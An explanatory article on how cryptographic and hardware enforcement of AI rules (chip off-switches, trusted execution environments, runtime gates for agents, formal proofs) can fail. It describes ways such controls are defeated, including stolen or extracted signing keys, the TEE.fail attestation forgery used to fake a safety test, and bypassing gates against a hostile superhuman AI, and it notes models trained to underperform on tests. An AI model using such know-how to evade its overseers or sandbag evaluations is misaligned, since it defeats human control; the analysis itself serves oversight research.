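# How cryptographic and structural enforcement of AI governance rules can fail

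## What it means to enforce AI rules by technical means

Most rules for artificial intelligence depend on people following them and on somebody being able to punish those who do not. Technical enforcement is the attempt to use cryptography or system design instead, either to block breaches or to keep evidence of them. Most of the tools come from ordinary computer security. The proposals to use them on AI are recent, and many concern the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models.

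Existing law makes very little use of technical enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from the University of Chester, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on computing figures reported by developers themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

Suppose a rule forbids developers from releasing a model until it has passed a safety test. Under policy alone, the developer's staff run the test, a manager signs a form, and a regulator may read the form some weeks later. A manager in a hurry can release the model first and do the paperwork afterwards, because no hardware or software blocks the release.

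Technical mechanisms could enforce the same rule at several points. The developer could encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model), and the computers that serve customers could decrypt them only after receiving a valid signed test result. The chip that ran the test could sign a statement of which test it ran, on which weights, and with what score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that acts earlier, in which the chips would require capability tests at intervals during training and halt the run if the model scored above a set limit.

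They also concede that a developer can train a model to underperform on a test, and that making tests robust against this is "a very difficult open problem". So the machinery can guarantee that a given test took place and produced a given score, but whether that score means the model is safe depends on the test.

### The building blocks

A *hash* is a fixed-length number computed from a file of any size by a set procedure. Even the smallest change to the file gives a quite different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The laboratory that runs the safety test records the hash of the weights it examined, so the developer cannot later pass off another model as the tested one.

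A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer has two linked numbers. The private key stays secret and is used to produce signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. If the laboratory signs the sentence "the model with this hash passed", any computer with its public key can confirm that its private key signed exactly that sentence. A *certificate* is a signed statement that something is true, often that a key belongs to a particular party. For example, the regulator issues one to confirm that a public key belongs to an accredited laboratory.

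The *root of trust* is the key or piece of hardware where the chain of checks ends, and it has to be trusted because no further check verifies it. If the serving computers accept anything signed with the regulator's key, that key is the root. In hardware, the root is often a secret stored in the silicon. On NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, it consists of keys that the manufacturer fuses onto the chip.

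*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about what software or configuration it is running. The chip that ran the safety test can use it to show that it loaded the approved test program and not an edited copy that passes every model. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. The laboratory's test could run inside a TEE on the developer's own machines, which would hide the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the laboratory.

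An *enforcement gate* is the component that checks every governed action against the rules before it can proceed. In the release example, it is the program that unlocks the weights. A *quorum* is the number of key holders or validators who must agree before a change takes effect, as when three of five regulators must sign before anyone can lower the pass mark.

### On the chip

The most drastic designs build the rule into the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. Each block has a usage allowance that is zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops performing its operation correctly and the chip's computations go wrong.

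To refill the allowance, the block generates a fresh random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser, perhaps a national regulator. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key hard-wired into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises the allowance. An old licence will not work because its number will not match the new one. Petrie estimates that with 128-bit numbers, the chance of generating one already used is about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

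Metering, expiring licences and the off-switch are thus a single mechanism. It keeps the chip off by default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location with no internet connection. Each block implementing it takes roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

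A cheaper variant uses firmware, the low-level software built into a device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a design that would disable any chip without an unused licence. Existing chips might support it within a year if they can verify firmware signatures, block a return to older versions and keep data in protected memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the political use of such licences as a "controllable pause button". A regulator or treaty body that judges the risk too high stops renewing the licences, and large training runs end when the remaining allowance is used up.

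Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, put the rule in a separate processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, has access to the instructions and data passing between them, and checks them against a set of rules. Both processors share an enclosure with sensors. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secret keys and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the AI chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the guarantee processor is separate so that it can be small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, and so that its makers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

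The rules in a FlexHEG device can change, and the power to change them could lie with the chip's owner, a quorum of states, or somebody in between. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. In Ansari's comparison of the two architectures, Petrie's scattered blocks gain strength from redundancy but lack a shared protective barrier, while FlexHEG has a barrier that engineers can harden but that is also a single point of failure.

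Trusted execution environments (TEEs) on existing hardware offer something weaker than prevention. They can provide hard-to-fake evidence of what software ran, but Petrie and Aarne note that the developer can still run other software outside them. A TEE by itself therefore supports claims about past use but doesn't block any use.

### At run time and in the record

Chips only perform arithmetic, so they are a poor place to enforce a rule such as "do not send customer data outside the company", which concerns how an AI agent uses its software tools. Enforcing that kind of rule requires a gate between the agent and the tools. Saltzer and Schroeder's classic work on computer security set out the principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends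 this principle to every step of an agent's work.

The gate in this design tracks what an agent has done during a session. An agent that has read a confidential file may not then send an outside email, although either action is allowed on its own. A gate that checked each request separately would allow both. Delegation cannot add authority, because the last agent in a chain holds only the permissions that every agent before it also held. Besides allowing or denying a step, the gate can pause, modify or defer it, pass it to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back a change already made. The gate also fails closed, meaning that no action proceeds unless every component concerned confirms it.

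In Tallam's implementation of the core, decisions took less than ten microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Tallam argues from the design's structure that its guarantees hold, but offers no formal proof and has not yet tested a full system against live agents. The gate is also deliberately limited to controlling actions. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page may still lead the model to plan a forbidden transfer, which the gate is meant to block.

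Enforcement in the record makes a breach discoverable but does not block it. The record is usually a log of signed entries, often with each entry containing the hash of the one before. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. Taps on every cable to the outside world would hash all traffic in both directions. The operator would keep the data, and the auditor would keep only the hashes. Later, the auditor would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

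The auditor needs to check only a sample of the records. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of them and the auditor checks *k*, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of one record in a thousand, however large the total traffic. The two sides also do not have to trust the same processor, because a passive optical splitter lets the operator see everything that goes to the auditor. Since the taps monitor only the boundary, they make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out but do not directly prevent the computation itself.

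### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness, using the published literature and no expert panel. Some appear twice below because their variants differ.

| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' usage and billing records; software that recognises AI training on cooperative clouds; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspension of cloud customers; export controls; licensing that rests on developers' reports |
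| Near-term (engineering, no basic research) | Identity checks on cloud customers; software-based location checks; chip registries; attestation with commercial TEEs; external limits on cluster size; full controls on chip production |
| Requires research and development | On-chip counting of operations; TEE attestation of AI workloads; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG; attestation that withstands states; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
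| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; on-chip limits on networking |

The methods that work today are mostly administrative and observational. Devices that could stop an unwilling developer still need research, and neither Petrie's blocks nor FlexHEG has been fabricated or tested against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take four more years before enough chips carry them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also reports that full on-chip governance is not available for most hardware, but that current hardware can protect a model's weights.

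Ansari rated TEEs lower partly because NVIDIA's version did not work across several chips at once, but that premise is out of date. NVIDIA now describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, as protected across the full rack, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform of its kind. This removes an obstacle for tests and smaller workloads. But frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, more than one rack holds, and TEE designers generally do not try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks.

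Location checks are closest to becoming law. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of such checks, reports a demonstration on H100s. In November 2026 the US Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, to the annual defence bill. The industry said publicly that the bill's tracking mandates were "potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's representatives had privately told a co-sponsor of the bill that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

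The bill would require much less than the designs above. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition under which periodic on-site audits would count as a "chip security mechanism". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves more invasive measures for later study.

### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

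How strong the hardware must be depends on who attacks it, and Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. One kind is commercial actors who want to escape licence fees or reporting duties. They work mainly through software, by altering weakly protected firmware or disguising one workload as another. Signed firmware and hardware roots of trust can in principle counter these attacks.

Well-resourced non-state groups can use commercial equipment to attack selected chips physically, for instance by inferring secrets from power consumption or disturbing the voltage during a licence check. Ansari doubts Petrie's figures here because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that 40,000 transistors leave little room for the circuitry that resists such attacks. Petrie relies instead on the number of circuits, since an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate ones on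 every chip.

Nation-states have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits directly, but each chip must be edited separately, so editing thousands is economically implausible. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more dangerous, because it would affect an entire production run.

Ansari concludes that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. For companies and non-state groups, cheating should cost more than complying. When a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave traces that an inspector can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which accounts for declared nuclear material, visits sites and monitors them remotely, but does not make it impossible to divert material. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that although some tamper-evident seals from the Cold War can apparently be broken, breaking them unnoticed on a large share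 of a data centre's chips would probably be difficult.

The argument is sound for an adversary who wants to stay hidden but has little force for one who does not mind discovery, which is why Petrie and Aarne distinguish two uses of enclosures. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what chips did in the past. An enclosure meant to restrict what chips do in future must disable the chip before the attacker gets through, and they think states can likely defeat even the best enclosures now available.

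Ansari lists weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. Chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up, the agency works only with the consent of the states it inspects, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Copying matters most for the release rule, because an inspector who finds a broken seal a month later cannot recall the weights. Tamper evidence therefore works much better for breaches that others still have time to respond to, such as a long training run in a known building, than for a single irreversible act.

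### What counts as failure

Enforcement fails when it lets a forbidden act take effect, when it blocks a permitted act, or when nobody can tell whether the rule was followed. Under the release rule, it fails if an untested model goes on sale, or if a model that passed its tests stays locked because the licence server is down. It also fails if the log contains a pass and a release but no one can establish that both concern the same model.

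Enforcement can also fail by disrupting legitimate work, though discussion tends to centre on forbidden acts. Petrie makes it a security goal that nobody can use the blocks to shut down legitimate work, and Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare. The rate must be very low at scale, because if each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm in three years, operators would face about ninety a day. Uncertainty about compliance also does damage, particularly between rival states, because a government that cannot prove it has complied looks much like one that has cheated.

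The causes of failure fall into seven classes, and most of them can lead to more than one of these outcomes.

- Key compromise: someone other than the rightful holder can use a secret key, or someone gets the holder to misuse it.
- Broken cryptography: the keys stay secret, but a flaw in the mathematics or its implementation lets an attacker forge what only a key holder should be able to produce.
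- Altered artefacts: someone changes a thing whose integrity the enforcement relies on, such as the model weights, the rule file, the gate's software or the chip.
- Spliced or missing records: someone joins genuine records into a sequence that never occurred, or an event never enters the record at all.
- Denial of service: an attack or an accident keeps the enforcement from working, and the system must either stop (fail closed) or carry on unchecked (fail open).
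- Collusion or deadlock: enough key holders conspire to approve a harmful change, or too few agree to approve a necessary one.
- Rules that stop fitting the world: everything works as designed, but the rule no longer catches what its authors were worried about, as when a limit on training compute misses a dangerous model that needed less.

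## The argument that a rule cannot be broken, and what it assumes

Some designers of technical enforcement claim that it prevents any breach from taking effect, rather than just deterring or exposing breaches. They claim this holds even when the AI is hostile and more capable than its overseers. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that would be "computationally infeasible to break, even for future AI", given certain assumptions.

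The argument needs eight premises, and each of the seven classes of failure denies at least one of them.

| Premise | Failure that denies it |
|---|---|
| 1. Every effect passes the gate | Missing records, since an act that goes around the gate leaves no entry in its log |
| 2. The gate and the rules in force are the ones their authors signed | Altered artefacts |
| 3. The signing keys are in the right hands | Key compromise |
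| 4. The mathematics holds | Broken cryptography |
| 5. The record is complete and true | Spliced or missing records |
| 6. The gate stays available | Denial of service |
| 7. Those who authorise changes are sound | Collusion or deadlock |
| 8. The rules are adequate | Rules that stop fitting the world |

If all eight hold, no rule-breaking act takes effect.

Some designs depend more on certain premises than others do. A gate that checks each action in isolation doesn't need a record of earlier actions, but Tallam's session-tracking gate does. If its history omits that an agent read a confidential file, the gate will allow an email that the rules forbid after such a read. Availability matters mainly when a gate fails open, meaning that it allows actions it cannot check. If the rules are inadequate, the argument still shows that nobody breaks the signed rules, but it doesn't show that following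 them prevents harm.

Several premises are not mathematical, so no proof can establish them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which proposes a similar gate, concedes that its architecture gives "no unconditional safety guarantee" if an attacker compromises the gate or the signing root.

### Governable AI

The main example in Wang and colleagues is a self-driving car. The AI sends steering and braking commands to a separate controller, where a small program called the rule enforcement module (REM) checks each one. The REM passes a compliant command on to the motors and brakes and replaces a non-compliant one with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. A rule might limit the steering angle according to the car's speed. The rules are in a separate file, written in near-natural language, so traffic officials can change them without programmers.

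The controller contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip used to check the signatures on the operating system and the REM as they load. Two signing terminals, one for the REM and one for the rules, stay outside the car, offline and normally switched off. To approve new rules, an official plugs in a USB device that generated its own private key and never releases it. The terminal hashes the rules and the device signs the hash. The REM loads the rules only if the signature matches its built-in public key. The design can also require signatures from several officials.

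The imagined adversary has "infinite intelligence". It knows the full design and source code, can find every vulnerability, and wants a catastrophe. Three assumptions limit what it can do:

- H1: the AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices.
- H2: the AI attacks only through software and networks. Software attacks on hardware count, but physical attacks do not.
- H3: humans can write a reasonable set of rules that, if fully enforced, prevents serious harm from foreseeable risks.

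H3 is the assumption that the rules are adequate. The paper defends it by arguing that officials can update the rules, so the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks. H2 is the assumption that nobody physically alters the gate or steals the keys by physical means. This is reasonable for a car whose AI has no hands, and the paper explicitly excludes the case of a robot that solders the AI's output to the controls. H2 is much less reasonable for AI chips in a data centre, whose owner may be the adversary.

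### Nine attack paths

Wang and colleagues list nine ways the system could fail and argue that the design blocks each one. Several of the defences depend on others.

| Attack path | Defence | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| P1: flaw in the REM | Short code, exhaustive testing, formal verification | The REM staying small |
| P2: gaps in the rules | Experts and public bodies write them | H3 |
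| P3: AI bypasses the REM | The operating system lets only the REM reach the controls | P5 |
| P4: altered REM | Signature check on loading | P6 |
| P5: compromised operating system | Checks from start-up onwards | The trusted platform |
| P6: compromised trusted platform | The platform protects itself | H2 |
| P7: altered signing software | Signature check on loading | P6 |
| P8: altered rule file | Signature check on loading | P4, P7 and P9 |
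| P9: leaked private key | The key never leaves its chip | H2 |

Most of the chains end at the trusted platform, but the only argument for the platform's safety is a one-sentence claim that it can protect itself against software attacks.

The operating system is another gap. A signature check shows that the software being loaded is the software somebody signed, but a correctly signed operating system can still contain an exploitable flaw. The prototype runs on Linux, a very large program, and the adversary can by definition find every vulnerability in it. One serious flaw could let the AI reach the controls without going through the REM. The paper argues for freedom from bugs only in the REM itself, but it also suggests building the REM on general-purpose rule engines such as Drools, which makes exhaustive testing harder.

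The experiments are small. Linux blocked attempts to run an altered REM or open an altered rule file, and it stopped a hostile process from opening the port to the controls. The kernel (the core of the operating system) was intact, so the test did not cover an attacker who had already taken it over. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, planned routes across grids. Its success rate was 90% on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7, and it rose to 100% on all three when the REM sent illegal moves back for another attempt. These results show that the components work as intended in ordinary use, but they are little evidence of how the components would perform against an infinitely intelligent attacker.

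### The proof

The formal proof assumes three cryptographic axioms. Each public key has exactly one matching private key (CT1). Verifying a signature with the matching public key returns exactly the data that was signed (CT2). Different inputs never have the same hash (CT3). Nine steps, S1 to S9, are meant to show that the loaded module is the genuine REM, that the loaded rules are the genuine rules, and that every command reaching the car is therefore acceptable.

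The trouble starts at S1, which states that

verify(sign(hash(*x*₁), private key), public key) = hash(*x*₂)

holds exactly when *x*₁ = *x*₂ and the two keys match. If the keys match, this does follow from the axioms. If they don't, CT2 rules out only that verification returns the hash of *x*₁. It could still return the hash of some other file *x*₂, and the system would then accept *x*₂ on the strength of a signature made with the wrong key. That is a forgery, which is the very thing the proof has to exclude.

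The standard repair is to assume unforgeability, which means that no attacker with feasible computing power can produce a valid signature without the private key, even after seeing signatures on messages of the attacker's choice. Wang and colleagues mention this property when they discuss signing tools, but they don't include it in their axioms. Adding it would also mean giving up the assumption of unlimited intelligence in one respect, because the property holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

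CT2 also fits only some signature schemes. RSA verification reverses the signing operation and recovers the padded hash. In ECDSA and Ed25519, which the paper also lists as suitable, the verifier checks an equation and gets only a yes or a no. The proof as written therefore doesn't apply to them, although an unforgeability axiom would cover all three schemes.

The proof also has gaps unrelated to cryptography. The formal version of H3 states that a suitable set of rules exists, and the proof treats the rules that officials signed as that set without showing that they are. It does not model the controls, so it cannot show that commands reach them only through the REM. It identifies which key made a signature but not who used the key. The arguments against bypass and key theft appear only in prose.

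McCann (2026) gives a more careful proof and lists its assumptions. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann used the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify 454 theorems about a gate for AI workflows. The result assumes that Rocq and two software libraries can be trusted, that the running system faithfully follows the model, and that there are no effects outside the model, such as hardware faults or side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use).

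The assumption about the running system was false at first. McCann fed random inputs to both the system and its formal specification, and on the 188th they disagreed. The specification allowed a command that the system refused, because two parts of the software used different names for the same permission. After a fix, more than 70,000 random tests produced no disagreement. This bug blocked a permitted action, but a similar mismatch could also let a forbidden one through, and the proof would still be valid.

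### Infinite intelligence and finite keys

Wang and colleagues also write that if keys stay secret and the cryptographic assumptions hold, even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every possible key. They calculate that if each of the world's eight billion people contributed a 128-core computer, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

The claim about key search is true of an ideal symmetric cipher, where both sides share one secret key and the cipher has no structure to exploit. Signatures use public-key cryptography, in which the public key defines a mathematical problem whose solution reveals the private key. The problem is factoring a large number for RSA, and computing a discrete logarithm on an elliptic curve for ECDSA and Ed25519. An attacker can work on the problem directly without trying most of the possible keys. The paper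 also names factoring and discrete logarithms as the basis of modern cryptography, which seems inconsistent with its claim about key search.

Known methods solve the elliptic-curve problem behind a 256-bit key in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps rather than 2²⁵⁶. On the same eight billion computers, at one step per clock cycle, that would take about 3.5 billion years. Breaking the key this way is still far out of reach, but human mathematicians have already cut the time by a factor of about 10³⁸, and an infinitely intelligent AI would presumably look for further shortcuts. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

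Most threat models limit the attacker's computing power instead. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a design for controlling which tools AI agents can use, assumes an attacker who cannot break standard cryptography and whose computing effort grows only moderately with key length. This is more coherent than assuming infinite intelligence, because it makes explicit that the design depends on the mathematics holding.

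Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe an AI agent whose every action must pass a logic solver, and treat the model as a superhuman adversary. They list what this adversary "CANNOT" do, including bypass the monitor, tamper with the solver or rewrite the rules, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels. Their guarantee may well hold under these conditions, but it is harder to establish whether the conditions would hold for a real superhuman system.

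### Aegis

*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) presents Aegis, which applies the idea to software agents, and reports more measurements. Aegis ties an agent to a sealed policy file at creation. One component checks every proposed output against the policy. Another releases the output only if it has a valid "proof of conduct", a cryptographic proof of compliance that outsiders can check without seeing inside the model. A third keeps a hash-chained log. Amending the policy requires a quorum and a new root of trust, and a verified breach shuts the agent down automatically.

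Mazzocchetti ran two kinds of test. The first changed the policy's hash while the system was running. Over 100 trials, proof verification took a median of 238 milliseconds. The second compared an agent under Aegis with an ungoverned one on matched tasks, over five runs. The governed agent's published behaviour stayed within policy in 98.2% of episodes, compared with 65.7% for the ungoverned agent. Aegis vetoed 12.3% of episodes and added a median of 9.4 milliseconds to publication.

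The tamper test shows that Aegis can detect a changed policy hash and shut down quickly. But this is the simplest kind of tampering to detect, and since a hash comparison gives the same result every time, the 100 repetitions mostly measure speed. Mazzocchetti did not test stolen quorum keys, a forged proof or an altered checking component. The altered component matters most, because attackers in the threat model can reach the system's memory and files, and Aegis has no hardware root of trust yet. An attacker with that access might be able to change the checking component along with the policy.

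The comparison of agents provides even less evidence about cryptography. The ungoverned agent had no gate of any kind, so the improvement could come from checking outputs, with or without proofs. Vetoes alone can't explain the improvement either, because even if every veto had stopped a violation that the ungoverned agent would have committed, compliance would have risen only from 65.7% to 78.0%. The remaining 20 points must come from something else, perhaps another difference between the agents, since the ungoverned one also kept no memory between steps. And 1.8% of the governed agent's episodes still ended outside policy, which is hard to reconcile with a design meant to make violations impossible to execute.

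The two latency figures also seem inconsistent. Mazzocchetti defines the publication overhead as the time added by generating and verifying a proof, so it is unclear how the overhead can be 9.4 milliseconds when verification takes 238 milliseconds. The longer time comes from the tamper trials and may include detecting the mismatch and rechecking the system. But Mazzocchetti also calls it fast enough for "near real time gating", which suggests that it applies to ordinary outputs. An operator could not tell from these figures how much time a proof would add to each action.

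A fairer test would run the same agent with and without a gate, and then compare a plain gate with a cryptographic one. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, made the first comparison using an airline customer-service agent. Four simple checks without cryptography raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of trials with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. They also audited each check and found differences that a single overall score would have hidden. One check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time.

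Mazzocchetti acknowledges many of these limits. The tests were internal and did not cover adversarial prompts, poor networks or failing validators. Validators could collude, and people still have to write the policy and settle conflicts between jurisdictions. The code is closed, and Mazzocchetti founded the company behind Aegis and owns the intellectual property. Mazzocchetti concludes only that the approach is feasible enough to deserve closer study.

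### Rules that a gate can check

Mazzocchetti also notes that contested legal or ethical norms are hard to turn into rules a machine can enforce. A gate cannot fully enforce some rules even when everyone agrees on them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate acting before irreversible actions can fully enforce only "never" rules, and only those whose relevant history fits in its memory. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient qualifies, because the gate can keep a running total. So does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

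A gate cannot guarantee the rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." It can't take back a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers raises a different problem, because something has to decide what counts as personal data. If that judge makes mistakes, the gate can miss fewer breaches only by raising more false alarms, and no proof about the rest of the system changes this.

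In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a further limit on gates that approve whole programs in advance: no set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. The paper's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture.

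A gate that must never approve an unsafe program will therefore refuse some safe ones. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose, which a hostile AI might do. The REM avoids the problem by checking one command at a time. A gate for coding agents can do something similar by monitoring a program as it runs and blocking the forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

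### The case for building gates anyway

A gate can be worth having even if the claim that its rules cannot be broken is false. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which traces the messages and documents that may have influenced an action and checks the action against explicit rules. It does not attach a cryptographic proof to each action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack agents through planted instructions, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. In separate customer-service tests, the median check took less than a millisecond.

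With the protection in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts, and if the policy expresses what the user wants. These are three of the eight premises, and the people who stated them openly still found the system useful.

The best argument for gates is that they don't depend on the model to detect an attack or follow the rules. In the airline tests, 78% of the ungated agent's failures were silent, meaning the booking database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. A correct gate blocks a known violation every time, regardless of the model's reasoning. The rules and the checking code can also be small enough for people to inspect, unlike the model.

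Cryptographic proofs help when the person relying on the gate doesn't trust whoever runs it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes translating a rule into polynomial equations and requiring an agent to attach a short proof that its action satisfies them. The recipient can check the proof without rerunning the computation or seeing private data. Gabbay acknowledges that the proof does not show that the rule was wise, that the translation was free of bugs, or that anyone managed the proof system's settings properly. It could still help a regulator who has to rely on a developer's computers. A company checking its own agents on its own servers would probably get most of the benefit from a plain gate.

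## Stolen, extracted and misused keys

Even a gate that works perfectly will accept an order if an unauthorised person signs it with a valid key. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, describes a gate for AI agents in large companies and guarantees that every action it admits carries a verified authorisation. One condition of the guarantee is "intact keys", which depends on people, buildings and hardware.

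Key compromise takes several forms:

- Theft from a network: an intruder breaks into a computer that stores the key and copies it. The holder still has the key and may notice nothing.
- Extraction from hardware: the key never leaves its chip in normal use, but an attacker works it out from the chip's behaviour, such as its power use or its traffic with memory.
- Weak generation: the device that made the key used too little randomness. A 256-bit key derived from a 32-bit random number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all.
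- Misuse by a lawful holder: an official with genuine access signs something the rules forbid.
- Coerced or deceived signing: a threat or a court order makes the holder sign, or the holder is mistaken about what the message contains.

The theft, extraction or misuse of a signing key can go unnoticed because a signature check doesn't show who used the key. An altered file fails its hash check and a crashed gate stops work, so those failures are easier to notice. A signature check takes only a message, a signature and a public key, and a forgery made with the real private key passes every test that a genuine signature passes. Stricter signature checks don't help, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a laboratory that notices a pass it never issued.

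### What each key is worth to a thief

| Key | What a thief could do with it | What might expose the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-signing | Put a weaker rule file into force on every gate that accepts the key | The file in force differs from the regulator's own copy |
| Model-signing | Pass off an untested or altered model as an approved one | The laboratory has no record of the test |
| Log-sealing | Rewrite old entries and seal the log again | An outsider's checkpoint no longer matches the log |
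| Attestation | Claim that a chip ran approved software when it did not | One chip's identity turns up in two places, or an inspector visits |
| Chip-licence | Authorise chips to run without the regulator | Chips draw power although the regulator issued no licence |

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many machines accept it. An attestation key usually belongs to a single processor, so a thief can forge statements only from that processor. A chip-licence key could cover a country's entire stock of AI chips. In Petrie's off-switch design, the public key used to check licences is part of the chip's circuitry, so a regulator who lost the matching private key would have to replace the chips to change it, unless the designers had built in a spare.

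### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that attestation keys are much cheaper to extract than many people had assumed. They built a device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000. They made it from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

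The server versions of these TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can work out the signing key from the pattern of repeats that appears while the processor is signing. Intel's older TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and the server version had to cover a terabyte.

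The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines by recording a single signing operation, even though the machines had every security update and Intel's system rated them as fully trusted. With such a key, they could sign a statement that any software was running in a TEE when it was actually running on an ordinary computer without one. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others).

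Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation for AI chips without taking any key from an NVIDIA chip. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's protection on the H100 relies on a trusted Intel or AMD processor in the same server to attest to the whole system. Once they could forge the processor's part of the attestation, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running the workload unprotected.

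Under the release rule, a developer could use the same method to fake proof that the approved safety test ran inside a TEE, while running an edited test that passes every model. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful attack would leave little evidence.

### "Out of scope"

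Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were out of scope. Intel did not dispute that the attacks work, and had already acknowledged that two earlier devices for such attacks could be used against attestation keys. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation because it also considered such attacks out of scope.

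The security technologist Bruce Schneier disagreed, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. The makers' position is defensible for the customers they mainly sell to. A bank that rents a protected machine from a large cloud provider worries about hostile software and stray administrators, and can reasonably expect the provider to secure its premises. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards TEEs that add very little overhead, even if this makes them less resistant to physical attacks, and concludes that customers have to trust the provider to guard the hardware.

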